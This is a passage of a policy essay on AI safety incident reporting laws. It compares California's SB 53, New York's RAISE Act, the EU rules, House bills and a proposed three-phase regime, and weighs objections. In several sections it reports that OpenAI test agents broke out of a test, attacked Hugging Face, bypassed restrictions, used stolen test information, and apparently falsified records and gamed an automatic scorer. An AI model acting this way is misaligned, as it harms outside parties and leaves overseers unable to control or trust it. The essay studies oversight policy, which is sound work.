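| California's SB 53 | Harm from stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophe; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Large developers publish how they respond to incidents | None | None after an incident | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
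| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | Similar to California | None | None after an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, breached rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A safety framework and procedures for spotting incidents | Code: a root cause analysis | Officials may test a model or appoint experts, but no incident requires it | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |

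Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. In an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that all three states use the same definition of a reportable "critical safety incident".

SB 53 requires little response planning. A large developer must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, which it could do in a few paragraphs. It does not have to show that a cloud provider has agreed to help or that anyone has rehearsed the response.

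The American and European rules differ sharply on weight theft. Under California's definition, stolen weights count as an incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft would not have to report it to the state until somebody was hurt, and by then the report would be of little use. Under the European code, the developer would have five days to report the theft, and a final report would normally be due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

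The European duty also has a gap, because the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. A developer could argue that the duty doesn't cover an incident involving only an unreleased model, and much of the trouble in 2026 came from such models.

### Did the Hugging Face attack count?

Three of the four categories in the state laws require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face attack caused no such harm. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer. Arnold and Llerena divide this category into three tests, and an incident must pass all three.

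- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But one could also say that they used every means available to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- **This happened outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** The attack happened during a test of hacking ability, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether agents would attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably passes.
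- **The behaviour demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest test to pass. The attack injured nobody and cost little, and most improvements in a model's abilities could be said to raise the risk somewhat.

Arnold and Llerena published in July, before the main reviews. METR and Redwood's later findings about falsified records and the automatic scorer make it easier to argue that deception occurred. They do little to show that the incident meets the third test, and California seems to have read its law the same way. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that state officials said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but GovAI notes that the European rules do not require an independent investigation either.

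More fundamentally, a developer has to know a lot about an incident before it can tell whether it must report it. The report should trigger the investigation that determines whether a model deceived anyone. Arnold and Llerena would still require reports of deception and loss of control, but they would also require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. These criteria are broader, and "unexpected" is vague for a statute, so they want an agency to be able to refine the list.

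They also object that reports are required to include little more than the date and a short summary. From such a report, officials could not tell how hard the test environment was to escape, whether earlier incidents had given warning, or under what conditions the developer planned to restart.

California may fix some of this. On November 18, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts he had convened in September. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they would widen incident reporting, require developers to have verified protocols for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The verification requirement would go further than SB 53, which only requires a description. The legislature would have to pass these proposals.

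### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

No federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. The main federal instrument is the accord that Trump and six companies signed at the White House on September 29. It commits the companies to find and fix safety problems, but Delo notes that it sets no reporting deadline and does not require them to notify regulators. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

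After a meeting on December 3, the White House said the accord's signers had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. These promises are better than the original ones because outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and none of the milestones includes a response plan or a post-incident review.

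Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, on October 4 and gave it 120 days to submit recommendations. In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) counts the 120 days from October 15, when the group adopted its charter. The recommendations are due on February 1 or February 12, 2027, depending on which start date applies.

The group's leaders have talked about legal requirements but have not yet proposed any. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the group's chair, said on October 17 that the public wants the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he cited Anthropic's stray visa applications to explain why the group was considering mandatory reporting. The same week, the group's leaders warned companies that they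 would not tolerate late notification. But Stan reports that the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, and it cannot issue any because it is not a regulator.

By November the emphasis had shifted towards incentives. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official designing the reporting system, described progress on national reporting standards on November 12. The task force also discussed legal relief, but accounts differ on who would receive it. The Egyptian newspaper Al Shorouk, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the task force had asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would come forward. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, says the relief is for companies whose defences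 AI has overwhelmed. CNA likewise refers to infrastructure providers reporting attacks without fear of legal consequences.

The second reading seems more likely, because the group's statement, which Geller quotes, refers to organisations that until recently had reasonable protections. The difference matters because protecting a hospital that reports a break-in encourages victims to speak, while protecting the developer whose agent broke in would weaken one of the few financial reasons it has to prevent another.

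### The bills in Congress

Two House bills would create a federal reporting duty. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, on June 25 (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026), about two weeks before the Hugging Face attack. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes the bill's terms. The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Their developers would have seven days to report dangerous activity, including attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI. They could file an incomplete report and add to it later. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have 48 hours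 to notify congressional leaders.

The bill applies even when no one is injured, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack and would certainly cover a theft of model weights. Its weak point is the seven-day deadline, which suits a regulator studying trends but is far too long for officials who need to help contain an incident.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) goes further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. As introduced, it would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours, including unauthorised access to weights or loss of control, even if no harm resulted. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including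 risk-management frameworks and independent audits. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. But it would give officials no power to demand documents about an incident, so they would learn only what the developer chose to report.

The bill would also displace state law. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

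On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal one. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who decides which law is more protective. Suppose a state demands notice within 24 hours, but only when someone is hurt, and the federal law allows 72 hours but also covers stolen weights. Each law is stronger in one respect, so comparing them duty by duty would let the state keep its deadline for injuries while the federal rule covered thefts.

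Neither bill had become law by early December. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, because he had not agreed to her changes. Delo describes both bills as stalled. If they do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, they will die and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

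The next Congress will be friendlier to such requirements. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Moran will be in the minority, but he co-chairs a new cross-party AI safety caucus that intends to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. Even if every Democrat voted to override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs of supermajorities for mandatory incident reporting to Congress, though he calls this less clear than the support for some other measures. He wants strong AI laws and may be reading the signs generously. But in February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring incident reports within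 15 days, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The bill, written by a Republican, died in the state Senate.

### A three-phase regime with 24-hour notice

The fullest proposal for a legal duty dates from March 2025, before AI agents had caused an incident like those of 2026. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a regime with three phases.

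1. **Preparation.** Before release, the developer writes its "national security case", the set of claims that determines what it must later report.
2. **Rapid response.** The 24-hour notice goes to a government agency, through a phone line or mailbox that staff watch day and night. It describes what led up to the event, its effects and what the developer has done so far. The agency coordinates containment where necessary.
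3. **Hardening defences.** The agency may investigate the root cause, with access to documents and to the model itself. It may then order every relevant developer to make improvements, including those that had no incident.

Ortega justifies each phase by precedent. American nuclear plants must notify their regulator within one to 24 hours, depending on severity, and laboratories must report within 24 hours when a genetically modified organism escapes containment. Both rules apply even if no harm has occurred. In 2024, for example, a nuclear operator reported that a secondary containment building had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was in danger. One precedent for the third phase is the response to a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. The regulator began a research programme that led to new fire rules in 1980, but five years would be far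 too slow for AI.

These examples show that strict duties can work in dangerous industries. They are weaker evidence that the same duties would work for AI, because nuclear regulators have staff at every plant who might notice an event the operator failed to report.

Ortega's definition of an incident is easier to apply than most. An international definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, which an engineer on a night shift may be unable to judge. Checking an event against a list of written claims is quicker. But under Ortega's definition, developers benefit from claiming as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He doesn't say how strong the evidence must be before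 an event "weakens" a claim, and a company's lawyers would probably dispute that threshold.

Ortega notes that the cases could also cover systems a developer uses internally. If they had, and OpenAI had claimed in one that test agents could not reach the internet, it would have had to notify the government soon after May 26, about 46 days before the break-in.

Shorter deadlines alone would have achieved much less. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20. Its deadline would have been July 21 under Ortega's rule, July 23 under the FRONTIER Act, July 27 under Moran's bill and August 4 under SB 53. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, although it had no clear duty under American law to do so. A law would have needed to secure the warning in May and the full account in August.

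### The case for compulsion

Voluntary disclosure lets a company choose what to reveal and when. CNA reported in November that AI firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Arnold and Llerena add that a company that volunteers details attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. OpenAI's 38-page review exposed it to criticism that a rival with the same problem and no published review would have avoided. Requiring every developer to report removes this disadvantage.

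A second argument is that a large enough legal penalty can stop companies from leaving others to pay for a joint response. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California's would be $1 million per violation, which such a company could choose to pay and stay silent.

The hardest argument to answer for a legal requirement is that a developer can promise to phone the government at 3 a.m., but only the government can make sure that somebody competent answers. The natural recipient is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which the administration has renamed CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it had $10 million a year, no permanent leader and no recent published research. A voluntary accord among companies cannot fix that, but a statute can assign the job to an agency and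 fund it. However, the FRONTIER Act as introduced provides no money, so its reports might go to an office without the staff to read them.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer at the NSA, is more hopeful about self-regulation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he argues that it can be effective, provided that companies work closely with the government and others. The accord's deadlines at the end of December and January will be a fair test of this, but nobody can force a company to comply if it misses one.

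### Objections and replies

**Companies would comply on paper.** A legal duty to have a plan may produce only a document, and the oil companies and the Shoreham nuclear plant had elaborate plans that were useless. The law could instead require a result. For example, developers could have to stop a simulated escape within a set time, twice a year, in front of an outside observer who picks the scenario. Companies would still train for the test, but a team trained to stop an escape is better than a written plan alone. The objection does hold against a law that only requires developers to file a document, and SB 53's planning duty is close to that.

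**Reports could help attackers.** An account of how an agent escaped also describes a weakness, and a government store of such accounts would be an attractive target. Even CISA left its own keys exposed in a public code repository. But officials can warn victims without knowing the method, so the first notice can leave it out. The technical details can stay on the developer's machines, where investigators may inspect them. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. Secrecy can also go too far. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, even with those better able to act on it.

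**Legal exposure discourages candour.** This worry has grown since the Justice Department announced a task force on November 5 to organise its civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its stated targets are mostly misuse and fraud, but a developer's lawyer will still worry about who else might read an incident report.

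A legal duty to report incidents changes what a company's lawyers advise, because staying silent becomes an offence in itself. The government then gets a notice, but whether it is frank depends on legal protection for disclosures by the people who give evidence. Only companies that report on time should get any relief from penalties. Otherwise, a company that hid an incident for three months would be treated as well as one that reported it the same night. Relief also has to last long enough for people to rely on it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which had already lapsed once in 2025, was due to expire again in December 2026, according to CNA.

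**Legislators would fix the rules too early.** The state definition of a critical safety incident supports this objection. Legislators wrote it around mass casualties and deceptive models, but the first big incident was a break-in by agents taking a test. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, makes a related point about federal limits on state laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." He would rather let states try different approaches and give Congress examples to choose from.

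A statute can already require developers to notify victims, preserve logs and be able to stop a run, because they will need to do these things whatever the models of 2029 look like. The list of reportable events should be in regulations that an agency can revise. Arnold and Llerena expect some events to become less worth reporting once people understand them, so the agency should be able to shorten the list too. Waiting to legislate is also risky, because legislators who act in the weeks after a disaster will have less time to get the details right.

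**Smaller firms would carry too much of the burden.** Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, told the same panel that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses and may drive some services out of a state. CCIA's economist counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. He also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

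Few small businesses train frontier models, so a computing threshold exempts nearly all of them. The cost is modest for the few it covers. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time jobs. At $200,000 each, that is about $840,000 a year, less than 2 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $50 million. Several small developers could share a service and pay less. Schruers has a stronger case against inconsistent state requirements, since a company in the middle of an incident should not have to fill in four different forms. States could accept one common form and still keep their own deadlines.

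A threshold also misses small companies that matter, such as the testing contractor Irregular. To cover such contractors, the law would have to make developers pass their duties on to those that run their tests.

**Developers could use readiness to excuse weaker prevention.** A developer with an approved response plan may take a risk it would otherwise avoid, and tell critics that it can always shut the model down. Economists have debated a similar effect with seat belts. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers who felt safer took more risks, which cancelled out much of the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) later found that seat belts saved lives, and found no significant evidence that they led to more dangerous driving. Their finding is only mildly reassuring for AI, because careless drivers risk their own lives, while most of the harm from a careless developer can fall on others.

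The law can limit the damage by not letting a response plan count in favour of a release or a risky training run unless the developer has demonstrated each step the argument relies on. A mere promise to recover stolen weights, for example, would not count. Compulsory reviews also help, because they make failures of prevention public. These measures don't entirely remove the temptation to take more risks because a plan exists, but developers have taken large risks without good response plans, so keeping them unprepared does not seem to make them careful.

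### Partial and temporary duties

The law could make a developer's duties grow with the severity of the failure, which is one option between leaving everything voluntary and regulating AI companies like nuclear plants. A developer could keep its own record of near misses and send the government a summary every quarter. If an agent entered an outside system, the developer would have 24 hours to send a short notice and 60 days to explain the cause. If staff could not stop an agent, or model weights might have left the company, the developer would have to call the government at once and accept an independent review.

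The workload looks manageable. At the rate of disclosure between July and October 2026, the government would receive roughly 100 cases a year. If each took one official two weeks to examine, four or five people could handle them. The actual number would be higher because a wider duty would uncover more cases. Developers would have a reason to grade their own incidents as minor, so the thresholds should be events that a victim or cloud provider can see.

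Licences are the strongest option. A regulator could refuse to let a developer train or release a frontier model until the developer had passed a drill, and suspend permission if it failed a later one. This would cover unreleased models, and a rich company could not simply pay to ignore it, as it could with a fine. However, a licence gives officials control over far more than incident response. An administration could delay a licence to punish a company it disliked or to favour a competitor. That fear is reasonable given Anthropic's experience in June, when it had to guess why the government had restricted its models. A licensing law would need narrow grounds for refusal and a quick appeal to a court.

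Procurement is a gentler and faster route than legislation. The government could refuse to buy AI from any developer that lacks a rehearsed plan or rejects outside reviews, starting with new contracts. The requirement would take effect as each contract is signed, without waiting for a majority in Congress or the end of a veto fight. The terms should cover incidents anywhere in the company, because the model that escapes may not be the one the government bought. A developer could still give up federal work, and an agency that depended on its product might be slow to enforce the contract. Procurement would therefore work best on companies that already want government business, and would have little effect on one that sells only to consumers or publishes its weights.

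Expiry clauses address the worry about early mistakes, but their effect depends on which provisions expire. The June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew would have suspended, for three years unless Congress renewed the suspension, state laws on how companies build AI. If a federal law displaces state rules permanently while its own duties lapse, companies could end up with no duties at all. It is safer for the displacement of state law to expire first. The list of reportable events could expire every two years unless the agency renewed it, which would force officials to compare it with the incidents that had happened. The basic duties to notify victims, keep logs and accept a review after the worst incidents should stay in force until Congress repeals them, so that they don't end merely because lawmakers forget a deadline.
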